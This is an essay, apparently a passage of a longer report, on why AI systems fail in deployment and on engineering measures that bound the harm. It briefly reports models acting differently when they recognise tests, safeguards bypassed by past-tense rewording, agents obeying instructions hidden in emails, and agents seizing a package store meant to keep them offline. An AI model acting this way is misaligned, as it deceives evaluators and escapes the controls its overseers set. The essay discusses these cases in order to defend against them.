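Developers test a model before release, but it may behave differently in use. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the evaluation gap. For example, a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

One reason is that a model can look accurate on old records but be less useful in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a sepsis prediction model that used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis, but a tool that relies on it gives its warning after the doctor has acted.

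General-purpose models are even harder to test than a tool built for one purpose because people use them in so many ways. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Other researchers got past some models' safeguards by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

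An engineer who understands why a pump passed its test can often calculate what it will do at a higher pressure. Researchers usually can't calculate how a language model will behave in conditions they haven't tested. They have methods for studying what happens inside a model, but these require major simplifications and can be misleading.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. If such a model behaves better during tests, 3,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence about its failure rate in use, and 3,000 more of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence for such behaviour comes from experiments and may not carry over to real use.

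### Speed

A clerk who misunderstands a rule might make 20 wrong decisions before a colleague notices at the end of the day. An AI system that misapplies the same rule 1,000 times an hour makes 8,000 wrong decisions in an eight-hour day. Hourly checks would reduce that to 1,000.

Response time matters even more when a failure spreads. If the number of affected systems doubles every ten minutes, one failure becomes 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two hours. Stopping the spread after one hour instead of two prevents more than 98% of those failures. In the flash crash of 2010, prices collapsed within minutes, long before anyone understood why.

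People may also respond badly when AI fails if they have come to depend on it, as the Polish doctors who used it to find growths may have done. An organisation can therefore get good results with AI for years and learn how poorly its staff manage without it only when the system fails.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers did dangerous, complicated work under time pressure with very few accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of them as "nearly error free". They trained constantly, paid attention to small failures and let the people closest to a danger make decisions. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing.

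Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can copy this success. The original researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not show that these practices caused those records. The organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier could cancel flights in bad weather. An AI developer, by contrast, replaces its models every few months, cannot fully explain how they work, and may lose customers if it delays a release.

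The research shows that people can run some dangerous systems safely for decades. Developers could also copy the sailor's authority to stop an operation. That might have helped at OpenAI, where staff noticed the agents' message board in June but let the test continue. But stopping has to be safe. An aircraft that breaks off a landing at sea usually has empty sky ahead of it, but at a busy airport it may come close to another aircraft taking off. The driverless taxis that stopped during San Francisco's blackout got in the way of fire engines.

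Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He classed aviation and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he ranked much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how many accidents it had, which would make his argument circular.

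Their main objection is that tight coupling is usually a choice. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers can design other systems in the same way.

Safety also requires engineers to examine the whole system. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, and investigators concluded that the software had probably mistaken vibrations from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Similarly, a more accurate AI model will not necessarily make a hospital safer if the danger comes from how staff and other software use its answers.

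This criticism largely defeats the claim that serious accidents are inevitable, but it holds only if someone can design the whole system. A country can put one authority in charge of its airspace, but no one decides how many hospitals, banks and water companies should rely on the same AI model, because that results from thousands of separate purchases. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so a company that pays for spare capacity may lose business to one that does not.

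### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. When insurers and courts predict people's behaviour, they still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than 20 years to develop, because companies could expand their use only as fast as safety allowed. If adoption stays this slow, people will have time to find dangerous interactions while the consequences are still small.

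Much of the evidence on adoption supports the view that AI will spread slowly. Executives use AI for little of their week, and British financial firms rarely let it make decisions alone. However, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first making its goals safe. Surveys of today's systems cannot show what will happen with much more capable ones.

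The attack on Hugging Face exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks will come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development. OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind the attack, so slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face.

Many users can also come to depend on the same model, even if each of them is cautious. A hospital, a bank and a water company can each spend years testing a model before they trust it, and none of them may know how many others rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and oppose policies that would concentrate powerful AI in a few companies. They compare the danger to the 2000s, when malicious programs spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They favour competition and a wider choice of models. This should help when a supplier fails or an attacker finds a flaw in one model, but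 it will help less against mistakes that different models share.

### Better forecasts and smaller reserves

AI can also make complex systems easier to predict. The National Academies describe potential rather than measured benefits for power grids and traffic. These benefits are plausible because grid operators and traffic planners already depend on forecasts.

Whether a better forecast makes a system safer depends on how the operator uses it. Suppose a grid operator's demand forecast is usually wrong by up to 50 megawatts, so it keeps 60 megawatts of spare capacity. A new AI forecast is usually wrong by no more than 20 megawatts. The operator can keep the 60 megawatts and have a safer grid, or save money by keeping only 30.

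If the operator chooses the saving, the grid runs just as well on ordinary days. But suppose a heatwave unlike anything in the training data makes the AI forecast wrong by 50 megawatts. The old reserve would have covered the error, but the new one is 20 megawatts short. The operator would not see this added risk in its records until the heatwave. A regulator could prevent this by requiring enough spare capacity for unusual days, though customers would have to pay for it.

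### Measures that limit failure

Some protections work even if nobody can predict what an AI system will do. A company could let an AI agent pay bills but have its bank refuse any payment that would bring the agent's total for the day above $10,000. The company then knows the most it can lose through these payments in a day, whether the agent makes a mistake, follows instructions hidden in an email or behaves differently than it did in tests.

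Narayanan and Kapoor describe several such measures from older fields of engineering. "Least privilege" means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. A circuit breaker automatically stops an operation that passes a set limit, and a fail-safe puts a broken system into a safe state. Each of these measures works better against some mechanisms than others.

| Mechanism | Useful measure | Main difficulty |
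|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen interactions | Remove unnecessary connections and access | The AI system can do less |
| Shared causes of failure | Keep a backup that does not use AI | Staff and equipment cost money while they wait |
| Chain reactions | Check information before passing it on | Checks slow down ordinary work |
| Feedback | Record what people did in response to each prediction | The outcome without the prediction remains unknown |
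| Misleading tests | Introduce the system gradually and monitor it in use | Rare failures may appear only after wide adoption |
| Speed | Pause automatically and make actions reversible | Some actions cannot be undone, and stopping may be dangerous |

Using several AI models protects less than it seems to, because the models share some of their mistakes. Leveson and colleagues consider duplication one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard where possible. For example, a water company worried about an AI system adding too much chlorine could install a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose, which would also protect the public from tired operators and hackers.

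Limits have to cover groups of AI systems as well as individual ones. If the company runs 1,000 agents and each may spend $10,000 a day, a shared mistake could cost it $10 million in a day. A combined limit of $50,000 would prevent this, but five faulty agents could use up the allowance and stop the others from paying genuine bills. The company would also have to enforce the limit with software that the agents cannot change. Otherwise they might take control of it, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store that was supposed to keep them off the internet.
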